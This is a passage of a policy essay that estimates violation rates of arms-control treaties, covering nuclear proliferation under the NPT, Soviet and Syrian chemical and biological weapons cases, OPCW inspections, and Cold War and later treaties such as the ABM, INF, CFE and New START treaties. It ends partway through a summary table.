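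Wrong end dates affect a count of years in violation more than a count of violators. Jo and Gartzke date the end of Iraq's programme to 2002, but the American-led teams that searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had ended in 1991. Jo and Gartzke's dates give a total of about 95 member-years in violation up to 2002, including 11 years when Iraq probably had no programme. Removing those years would not change the number of violators.

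Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complained that programme dates are ambiguous and that researchers seldom check whether their results hold with a different set of dates. PNNL, an American government laboratory, tested a computer model of proliferation against Singh and Way's categories, which it took to represent the "truth" about each country. A model can score well on such a test by reproducing two scholars' judgements.

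### Why a few grams should not count as a bomb programme

In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA about experiments it had never declared. Its scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s, and in 2000 they had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77%. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, which is about 125,000 times the amount South Korea enriched.

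CSIS reports that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1991, and experts later concluded that it might have been less than a year from its first test. A tally of "states caught with undeclared nuclear material" counts Iraq and South Korea equally. Using that tally to estimate the danger of a new nuclear power would badly overstate the danger, because the tally includes laboratory experiments, which seldom lead to a weapon.

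The treaty also separates safeguards violations from attempts to get nuclear weapons. Article II bans making, acquiring or seeking help to make them, and Article III requires members to accept safeguards. A country breaches its safeguards obligations if a scientist there enriches even a tiny amount of uranium without reporting it, but it breaches the weapons ban if its president orders a bomb.

The amount of plutonium alone is a bad test, however. Romania separated only about a tenth of a gram in 1985, less than South Korea did, but it belongs among the violators because the work was part of Nicolae Ceaușescu's attempt to obtain a weapon. The IAEA's board found Romania in non-compliance but made no such finding against South Korea in 2004 or Egypt in 2005, when similar small experiments came to light there. Politics may well have played some part, since Romania's new government was reporting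 what a dictator it had overthrown had done, while South Korea and Egypt had their own reputations to protect.

A violation rate should count only cases with evidence that the state was seeking a weapon, such as an order from national leaders, military control of the work, or research on the explosive parts of a bomb. Small undeclared experiments should be counted separately, but they still matter because a team that has enriched a fifth of a gram of uranium has learned something about enriching a kilogram.

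### The states that stayed outside

India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Jo and Gartzke judge that Israel could assemble a bomb by 1966, two years before the treaty opened for signature. India tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein. Jo and Gartzke judge that both countries had usable weapons by the late 1980s.

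Comparing three out of three with the 0.5% for members is unfair because the count of outsiders leaves out Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which joined later. All three stayed out in the treaty's early years while running active programmes, as an essay republished by Bunk, a history website, recounts. South Africa built weapons, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Argentina and Brazil stopped in 1990 without a bomb and joined later that decade, so the count omits both of the outsiders that failed to build one.

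A fairer comparison includes only states that had a weapons programme. Four of the six states outside the treaty got the bomb, compared with one of the seven members. Membership may have caused the difference, or some states may have stayed out because they wanted the weapon more.

The Carnegie Endowment counts four states that gave up nuclear weapons: Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and South Africa. It also found that, since the treaty took effect, more countries had abandoned nuclear weapons programmes than had started them.

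### Kennedy's warning and the forecasts of the time

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them then. By the end of the 1970s there were eight at most, counting India's test and South Africa's first weapon, and today there are nine. Supporters of the NPT often cite the gap between 25 and nine as a measure of its success.

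Kennedy was warning of a danger, however, and his intelligence agencies were making better forecasts. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* scores 199 of their judgements, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether particular countries would seek nuclear weapons. Judged against Bleek's dates, analysts were right 49% of the time in 1957 and 1958, and 83% of the time from 1960 to 1966. Using Singh and Way's dates raises the second figure to about 87% and leaves the first unchanged, so the choice of dataset matters little here.

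The early mistakes were mostly false alarms. In the 1950s the agencies wrongly judged, at least twice for each country, that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany intended to get nuclear weapons. They expressed complete certainty in 14 of their judgements from 1957 and 1958, and eight of those were wrong. By the 1960s they were predicting restraint twice as often as proliferation, and they were usually right.

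This improvement came by 1960, eight years before the NPT opened for signature. Analysts could already see that most rich countries were not racing to build a bomb. Kennedy's upper figure is therefore a poor estimate of what would have happened without the treaty, and subtracting nine from 25 credits the treaty with restraint that had already begun.

### Iran in late 2026

Iran could still change the acquisition rate. It was still a party to the treaty in late 2026, and withdrawing requires three months' notice. Until a notice period ends, Iran must accept safeguards and may not build a weapon. The September vote to report it to the Security Council did not change those duties.

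Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% does not by itself breach the NPT, because the treaty sets no limit on enrichment for peaceful purposes. Iran's current breaches concern safeguards, but it is counted among the seven violators because of older evidence. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some of the work had continued until 2009.

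If Iran built a bomb, whether as a member or after leaving the treaty as North Korea did, acquisitions would double to 2 among 186 members, or 1.1%. Among the 23 members that have built an enrichment or plutonium plant, the rate would rise from 4% to 9%.

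## Chemical and biological weapons: how many members kept or used them

Few states can make a nuclear weapon, but many could make chemical or biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has never had inspectors, while the OPCW inspects members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Comparing the two treaties ought to help in judging how well inspection works, yet the proven violation rate is about 1% of members for both.

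### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the BWC, signed it in April 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Biopreparat worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases alongside the defence ministry's laboratories. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the United States had only pretended to give up its biological weapons in 1969, and there were no inspections in either country that could have shown them otherwise.

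At its peak in the 1980s the programme employed roughly 60,000 people, about half of them in Biopreparat, at several dozen sites. This estimate rests largely on the accounts of former insiders and includes guards, technicians and people who made actual vaccines. Much of the programme was standby capacity. Ken Alibek, who ran a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, later said that the plant could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war had threatened.

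In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States accused them of a treaty violation in 1980, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city to investigate. Tainted meat would not produce the pattern the team reported in *Science* in 1994: most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day, and farm animals had died further along the same line.

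By then two senior insiders had described the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek, who had become Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. Pasechnik's account led the American and British governments to demand access, and in January 1991 their experts toured four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied the allegations. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

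Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's laboratories, but the visits petered out in the mid-1990s, and foreigners never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories. Yeltsin's admission therefore proves that the Soviet Union violated the treaty for about 17 years, but not that all the work stopped in 1992.

### Iraq, South Africa and the current accusations

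Iraq, often listed as a second violator, was not yet bound by the BWC when it made its biological weapons. It signed the treaty in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. Before that war it had produced thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin and filled more than 180 bombs and missile warheads. Iraq said it destroyed these weapons in the summer of 1991, which would be within the nine months the treaty allows new members. But it hid the programme until 1995 and kept its main production plant, Al Hakam, until United Nations inspectors demolished it in 1996. Keeping the plant in reserve probably breached the treaty, though for a much shorter time than most accounts of Iraq suggest.

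South Africa is a clearer case of a violation, though it gets less attention. It ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, and in the 1980s its military ran a secret programme called Project Coast. Scientists from the programme told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998 that they had prepared anthrax, cholera and toxins to kill opponents of apartheid. The quantities were tiny compared with those in the Soviet programme, but the treaty sets no minimum quantity for a violation.

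The remaining cases are accusations. The US State Department judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes today, which both governments deny. It has said that it cannot tell whether China fully ended an old programme, and it has concerns about Iran.

In 2022 Russia took its own complaint, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, to the UN Security Council, where only China voted with it. In May 2026 its envoy in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, an essay from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, adds that in 2026 Germany did not file its yearly transparency report, its first such failure in 40 years. The missing report is very weak evidence of a weapons programme.

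### What CWC members declared and destroyed

A state that joins the CWC must declare any chemical weapons it has and destroy them under the supervision of OPCW inspectors. Eight members (Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States) declared a total of 72,304 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of these weapons in July 2023. Russia missed the treaty's final deadline of 2012 by five years, and the United States missed it by 11. Both delays were breaches, but neither state was trying to keep its weapons, so neither counts as a violator for missing the deadline.

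The total covers only what governments chose to declare. Libya and Syria both hid part of what they had, and Syria hid far more than Libya. When Libya joined in 2004, Muammar Gaddafi's government declared a stockpile but held back some mustard agent and artillery shells. The new government reported them in 2011, after rebels overthrew Gaddafi, and OPCW inspectors confirmed the find.

### Syria under Assad and after

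In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the CWC a few weeks later, under threat of American air strikes, so the attack violated the older Geneva Protocol but not the CWC. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Foreign ships carried the chemicals away in 2014, and the facilities have all since been destroyed.

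OPCW inspectors doubted the declaration almost from the start. They have raised 26 issues with it since 2014 and resolved seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The unresolved issues involve potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. Meanwhile, Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons, mostly chlorine dropped from helicopters.

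At first, the OPCW's investigators were authorized only to determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint OPCW–UN team to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State for two attacks with mustard agent. Chemists had found that the sarin from Khan Shaykhun contained the same distinctive impurities as ingredients from Syria's declared stockpile. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

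CWC members bypassed the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to give the OPCW its own attribution team. The team interviews witnesses, analyses samples and munition fragments, and reconstructs flights. It names a culprit when it has "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal court would use. Its latest investigation ran from March 2024 to December 2025 and concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The two teams have together attributed ten attacks to Assad's government.

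The members' response was slow. In July 2020 the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, name the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017 and resolve the outstanding issues in its declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty no member had received before. The United States had already bombed Syrian targets after the Khan Shaykhun attack and again in 2018, after a chlorine attack on Douma. None of these measures made Assad give up the hidden weapons.

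Inspectors found some of Syria's undeclared chemical weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let them in and handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed what his staff had suspected since 2014 (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*).

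The count is still unfinished. Syria declared 26 sites linked to chemical weapons, and the OPCW thinks more than 100 others may have been involved. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them a month earlier and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. This destroyed evidence, though it may have been carelessness rather than concealment, since experts from the old programme had told the inspectors about the cylinders. Israeli air strikes on suspected weapons sites had probably destroyed more evidence. Syria's envoy to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration to be possible.

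The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July 2026, as reported in Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

### Russia's poisonings and the war in Ukraine

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes in 2017. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed and Russia never declared. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that summer after handling a perfume bottle that contained the poison. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight,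 and German doctors traced his illness to a Novichok too.

OPCW laboratories confirmed the type of poison used in both attacks, but the organisation did not say who had used it. The case against Russia rests on national investigations, including a British public inquiry that concluded in December 2025 that President Putin had authorised the Salisbury attack. Russia denies involvement in either attack. The evidence against Russia is strong but does not amount to proof.

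Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Arias replied that any toxic chemical used to kill, natural or synthetic, is a chemical weapon under the CWC, and that the BWC might also apply.

Western governments expelled about 150 Russian diplomats after Salisbury and imposed sanctions after both Novichok attacks. CWC members also added Novichoks to the list of chemicals they must declare. Since 2023 they have refused to elect Russia to the Executive Council. Russia lost for the fourth time in November 2026 with 46 votes, according to *Russia failed to secure a seat on the OPCW Executive Council for the fourth consecutive time* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

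OPCW experts have visited Ukraine three times and confirmed the riot-control agent CS, a tear gas, in several battlefield samples. The United States, Germany and the Netherlands also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals. In July 2025 it asked for an OPCW visit of its own, which it hopes to get in 2027, according to Fenin (2026), in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*. The OPCW cannot officially name a culprit after any of these visits, because its mandate to attribute attacks covers only Syria. Members would have to vote to extend it to Ukraine.

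### The inspection nobody has requested

The CWC's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member that suspects another of a violation can demand one at any site, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No member has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the treaty took effect.

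The accuser bears most of the risk. It has to name a place, which may reveal how its spies found out. The accused gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country, then more time while the two sides negotiate access to the buildings. By then, a small stock of chemicals could be gone. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused can say the inspection cleared it. The accused can also demand an inspection in return.

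Governments have also had milder options than a challenge inspection. In 2021, 45 members sent Russia formal questions about Navalny's poisoning, and Russia replied with questions for them. In Syria, inspectors already had special rights of access under the 2013 disarmament deal, so a challenge inspection would have added little. The longer members go without requesting one, the more hostile a request seems.

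The United States says that Sudan's army used chemical weapons in the country's civil war. But the OPCW told its members in March 2026 that it has no authority to investigate on its own initiative and had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do so.

### Comparing the two rates

The table counts each state once per treaty, and each row includes the cases in the row above and adds more. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) puts the BWC's membership at 189. SIPRI's count of 190 would give the same percentages.

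| Standard of evidence | BWC, 189 members | CWC, 193 members |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | 2 (1.1%): Soviet Union, South Africa | 2 (1.0%): Libya, Syria |
| Adding strong but disputed cases | 3 (1.6%): Iraq | 3 (1.6%): Russia |
| Adding violations alleged by the US | 4 (2.1%): North Korea | 6 (3.1%): Burma, Iran, Sudan |

With so few cases, the 95% interval for the proven rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.8% for either treaty. The BWC is also 22 years older than the CWC and has accumulated roughly 7,000 member-years, compared with about 5,000 for the CWC. With three violators each, the rates are about 0.04 violators per 100 member-years for the BWC and 0.06 for the CWC, a difference far too small to be meaningful.

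The rate among capable members is much higher, at least for chemical weapons. Of the eight members that declared stockpiles, three (Libya, Syria and Russia) violated the ban, a rate of 38% with an interval from 9% to 76%. There is no matching figure for the BWC, because its members never had to declare what they held. All six states in the first two rows had working weapons while they were members. Of the seven NPT violators, only North Korea obtained working weapons. A state that decides to cheat on a chemical or biological ban will probably succeed in making the weapon, so the treaty has to deter states from deciding to cheat.

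### How much inspection explains

The two treaties' violation rates are almost the same, so inspections have little difference to explain. If anything, the BWC, which has no inspections, has the better recent record. Nobody has proven that any state violated it after 1997, the year the CWC took effect, while Libya and Syria have both broken the CWC since then. The likely reason is that chemical violations are easier to discover, not that inspections make states cheat.

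Outsiders very likely discover a larger share of chemical violators than of biological ones. An attack with sarin or chlorine kills or injures people within minutes and leaves residues that a laboratory can match to a source. An anthrax outbreak can be blamed on bad meat, and that Soviet explanation for Sverdlovsk held up for 13 years. A chemical arsenal also weighs tonnes and needs bunkers and special plants, while a biological one can start from a few vials in a freezer and grow in the same fermenters that make vaccines. To illustrate with invented rates, if outsiders discovered 80% of chemical violators but only 20% of biological ones, three known cases for each treaty would imply about four real chemical violators (2% of members) and 15 biological ones (8%).

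The weapons also differ in how much armies want them. Soldiers with masks and suits can survive a gas attack, and germs act slowly and may infect the attacker's own side. Erath (2026) notes in *Time To Fund the OPCW* a general view that chemical weapons have little military use, yet they have killed thousands since 1993. Assad used them mainly on civilians and lightly armed rebels who had no protection. Most governments have no such use in mind and would probably comply without inspectors.

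Russia offers a better test, because it belongs to both treaties. It destroyed some 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under CWC inspection, but apparently kept a nerve agent that is lethal in amounts small enough to fit in a perfume bottle. Its Soviet predecessor kept an entire biological weapons industry while a member of the BWC. Inspection seems to make it hard to keep an arsenal large enough for a war, but seems to do little to stop a state from keeping small quantities. Russia also had less money and less reason to keep an old arsenal after the Cold War, which may explain part of the contrast.

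Inspectors also played a smaller part in exposing hidden stocks than one might expect. Defectors revealed the Soviet programme, and Libya's and South Africa's secrets emerged after a change of government. OPCW inspectors knew that Syria's declaration was wrong, but they found the bombs only after Assad lost power.

### The talks on verifying the biological ban

BWC members spent six years negotiating how to add inspections to the treaty, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Members did not seriously return to the subject until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty.

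Compliance and verification is one of seven areas in which the group is supposed to make recommendations to a review conference in 2027. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by the American non-profit NTI, reports that delegates at the group's August session made progress on a body to review new science but remained split over controls on the transfer of biological materials. That left five negotiating days to finish the report.

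Those last days fell in December 2026. In a video message to the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). BWC members decide by consensus, so any of the 189, including one that is hiding weapons, can block a verification system.

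## Limits between rival powers: naval, missile and troop treaties

The nuclear, chemical and biological treaties each have about 190 members, most of which probably never wanted the banned weapon. A treaty between military rivals may have only two parties, and both usually have the weapons in question and a reason to want more. A violation rate per member is of little use when there are only two parties, because it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The size of each breach is more informative, as is whether the treaty's central limit (its cap on battleships, tanks or warheads) held despite it.

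### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Germany evaded it almost from the start. It rebuilt weapons factories abroad and passed off tanks as tractors, according to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control. From the mid-1920s German officers also trained secretly with tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union.

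The breaches were small at first. The army stayed close to 100,000 men until Hitler came to power in 1933, so the central limit held for more than a decade. But the secret work gave Germany the designs and trained officers it needed to expand quickly, and in March 1935 Hitler announced an army of 36 divisions, about half a million men.

The Allies had enough information, since in the early years their inspectors could go almost anywhere in Germany. The British politician Philip Noel-Baker, whom Dodge quotes, thought that the inspection system had worked and that the Allies had lost the will to enforce the treaty after 1925. But Germany had signed under threat of invasion, so its conduct is a poor guide to treaties that both sides wanted.

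### Overweight warships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and cruisers to 10,000. It also capped total battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The London treaty of 1930 also capped the total tonnage of smaller warships in the three largest navies.

Most of the cheating involved individual ships. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers were at least 10% over the limit. The British discovered one of them in 1936, when the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put in at Gibraltar for repairs. The United States interpreted one clause generously to add 3,000 tons to each of two aircraft carriers.

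German ships exceeded their official tonnage by more. The battleship *Bismarck*, officially 35,000 tons, displaced 41,700, or 19% more, and the cruiser *Admiral Hipper* was 45% over its official 10,000 tons. Germany never joined the Washington treaty, although Dodge counts it among the violators of that treaty's limits. Versailles limited its ships until 1935, and naval agreements with Britain did so afterwards. The British Admiralty rejected its own intelligence service's estimates of the *Bismarck*'s tonnage. It accepted the true figure only when the Soviet navy passed on its own estimate, 17 months after the British had sunk the ship.

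The *Bismarck* exceeded its treaty limit by 6,700 tons, which made it a tougher ship but did not give Germany another battleship. None of the five Washington powers exceeded its total tonnage limit for battleships while the treaty was in force. Japan was no longer bound by the treaties when it began building the *Yamato* in 1937, so that ship, at about 64,000 tons, did not violate any limit.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

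The ABM Treaty, as amended in 1974, let each side defend one area with up to 100 interceptor missiles. A country preparing to defend its whole territory would first need large radars, which take years to build. The treaty therefore required each side to place new early-warning radars along the edge of its territory, facing outwards.

In the summer of 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft. The Reagan administration called it an almost certain violation in January 1984 and a definite one in 1985. In 1987 the Soviets let a group from the US Congress inside, where they found an unfinished building.

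Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted in October 1989 that the radar was "a clear violation". Demolition had begun by the time of the 1991 American compliance report. The admission came six years after the sighting, but the radar never operated and the Soviet Union never built a nationwide defence.

Americans disagree about why Moscow gave way. Washington had warned that it would sign no new treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviets corrected the violation, and in its 1990 compliance report it credited this "uncompromising demand". Christopher Ford quotes that report in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a State Department paper that reviews the whole series of compliance reports. Dodge credits political change in Moscow. Both explanations are probably needed, since American pressure achieved nothing in 1984 but worked in 1989, when the Soviet government wanted an agreement.

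### Russia's 9M729 missile

By 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet. From then on, the treaty allowed neither country any ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

According to Ford, Russia secretly began developing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s, and started flight tests in 2008. American intelligence officials later described how Russia disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then to shorter distances from a mobile one. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned.

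The United States raised the 9M729 missile with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. Russia at first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant, and later said that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres. By early 2019 Russia had deployed about 100 of them, according to American estimates. That is roughly 5% of the number the Soviet Union had destroyed, but the treaty banned such missiles entirely, so its central limit had failed.

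NATO governments endorsed the American finding in 2018, but no inspector ever measured the missile's range, so the case is not proven. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but missile debris is better evidence than a secret intelligence assessment.

### Troops and tanks in Europe

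The CFE Treaty set equal limits on the weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep in Europe, including 20,000 tanks each, so that neither could launch a surprise attack. Before signing it in 1990, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered, which was legal but against the spirit of the agreement. In the mid-1990s, during its war in Chechnya, Russia exceeded a separate limit on forces in the Caucasus, and the other parties relaxed the limit. By the end of 1995, the members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

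Russia stopped exchanging data and accepting inspections in December 2007. In its compliance reports since 2010, the United States has called this a violation, because the treaty gives no right to suspend it. The reports also list as an objection that Russia kept troops in Georgia and Moldova, and later Ukraine, without those countries' consent.

Russia had fewer tanks than its share of the ceiling allowed when it suspended the treaty, so the central limits had held for as long as anyone could check them. But those limits were designed to stop either bloc from overrunning the other, and they did not protect Georgia, a small neighbour that Russia invaded eight months after the suspension with a small part of its legal arsenal.

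### The dispute over New START inspections

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Both governments paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance. Faulkner noted in *US accuses Russia of non-compliance with major nuclear arms control treaty* that the department did not accuse Russia of exceeding the warhead limit.

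A month later Bonnie Jenkins, the department's top arms-control official, said it had seen no evidence that Russia was over the limits. Dodge replies, reasonably, that such evidence would be hard to find once Russia had shut down the inspections. The department judged that Russia was probably under the limit of 1,550 warheads at the end of 2022, but in its January 2025 report it said that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

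A few extra warheads would make almost no military difference between arsenals of this size. The central limit probably held, or very nearly held, until the treaty expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep observing the limits for a while, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*.

### What the American compliance reports are worth

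The United States has published reports on Soviet and Russian compliance since 1984. They are the most convenient source of data on these treaties, though they come from one of the rivals. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires an assessment of every arms-control agreement in which the United States takes part, but not of treaties it has not joined, such as the landmine ban. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), the State Department writes the reports with the agreement of the intelligence agencies and after consulting the armed forces.

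In 2020 Ford, then the State Department's acting arms-control chief, reviewed the series of reports and found that Moscow complied more when its relations with Washington were better. The 1985 report listed nine cases of Soviet violations. Compliance improved as the Cold War ended and worsened again from the mid-2000s. Ford concluded that Russia treats its obligations as optional when relations are hostile, which is when limits on weapons matter most.

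The agreements on long-range nuclear weapons, including New START, were an exception to this pattern. Ford found that Russia had consistently complied with them. In June 2020 the American arms-control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, told The Washington Times (2020) that the forthcoming report contained nine Russian compliance failures and that its only positive finding was on New START. By the April 2025 edition, the U.S. Department of State had found Russia in violation of New START as well.

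Another possible explanation for Ford's pattern is that governments accuse rivals more readily when relations are bad. The reports would then show the same rise and fall even if Russian conduct had not changed. The timing of the proven violations does not fit his account very well either. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme in the early 1970s, when relations were unusually good. Russia was also testing the 9M729 while it negotiated New START, whose limits it then kept.

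A few of the American claims can be checked against later evidence. Soviet and Russian leaders confirmed the findings on the Krasnoyarsk radar and the biological programme. In the early reports, the United States also suspected the Soviet Union of nuclear tests above the agreed limit of 150 kilotons, but joint measurements from the late 1980s cleared it. In the 1984 report, the United States accused it of helping to make and use toxin weapons. The best-known evidence was "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, but scientists later concluded that the samples were mostly bee droppings. Accusations in these reports should be taken seriously, but not treated as proven without other evidence.

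A report that raises no new issue is also weak evidence of compliance. The 2010 to 2013 editions raised none under the INF Treaty, although Russia had been testing the 9M729 since 2008. In August 2013 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Don’t blame Moscow* cited the latest report to argue that claims of INF violations "don't hold water". Those claims concerned a different missile, but American officials had privately raised the 9M729 with Moscow three months earlier.

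The Federation of American Scientists objected to thin evidence in the reports, while Dodge (2015), in *State Department Is Misleading Americans About Russia’s Treaty Violations*, complained that the department was leaving out Russian violations. Both can be correct, since a report can give too little evidence for some charges and omit others for diplomatic reasons.

### Moscow's complaints about American conduct

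Moscow has also accused the United States of violations, and some of its accusations are stronger than Washington admits. In the 1980s it objected to new American early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, because the ABM Treaty required new radars to be on the edge of the United States. The United States replied that both sites already had older radars and that the treaty allowed it to modernize them. The complaint had some merit because the treaty's text did not settle the question, but the United States had announced the radars publicly.

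Russia's best complaint under the INF Treaty concerned the American missile-defence base in Romania, which opened in 2016. Its launchers were a version of the Mk 41, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States said that the land version lacked the equipment and software to fire them. In August 2019, just over two weeks after the treaty ended, it fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on land. The test was legal by then and did not use the Romanian launchers, but it showed that Russia's worry was technically reasonable. Even so, Russia was objecting to missiles that the launchers might have held, when it had deployed banned missiles itself.

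Two other INF complaints, about armed drones and the target missiles used in missile-defence tests, were weaker. The treaty's drafters had in mind missiles that fly one way to a target, and Russia was developing armed drones too.

Russia had a serious political grievance about the CFE Treaty. The original ceilings assumed two opposing blocs, but one had dissolved and several of its former members had joined NATO. Russia ratified a revised version of the treaty, but NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. The grievance was a good reason to renegotiate, but the treaty did not allow suspension on that ground.

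Russia argued that the United States could reverse its conversion of 41 bombers and 56 submarine launch tubes to non-nuclear use under New START. In July 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said Washington had confirmed it was ready to re-equip some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. If so, the complaint had substance, though re-equipping the aircraft after the treaty expired would not be a violation. None of the disputed American actions was a secret programme on the scale of Russia's 9M729 missile.

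### The pessimists' case and the reply

Dodge argues from a century of experience that arms control fails for political reasons that better inspection cannot fix. Governments buy weapons to achieve political goals, and a hostile state will not give up the weapons it needs for them. In her account, authoritarian states use treaties to restrain American programmes and ignore limits that become inconvenient for them, while democracies keep complying. Democratic leaders have staked their reputations on the treaty, so they are slow to admit that the other side is cheating, and they lose years in which they could have rearmed.

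She thinks the size of a breach hardly matters, because a hostile country that builds up its forces while fully complying with a bad treaty is just as dangerous as one that cheats. She recommends giving every American negotiation a "red team" to challenge its assumptions. She believes that without such changes, the United States would be better off with no arms-control treaties.

The main reply is that most of the breaches she describes left the central limits standing.

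| Treaty | Main known breach | Did the central limit hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Versailles | Secret tanks, aircraft and training, then open rearmament | Until 1933, for the army |
| Washington and London | Cruisers at least 10% overweight | Yes, for battleship totals |
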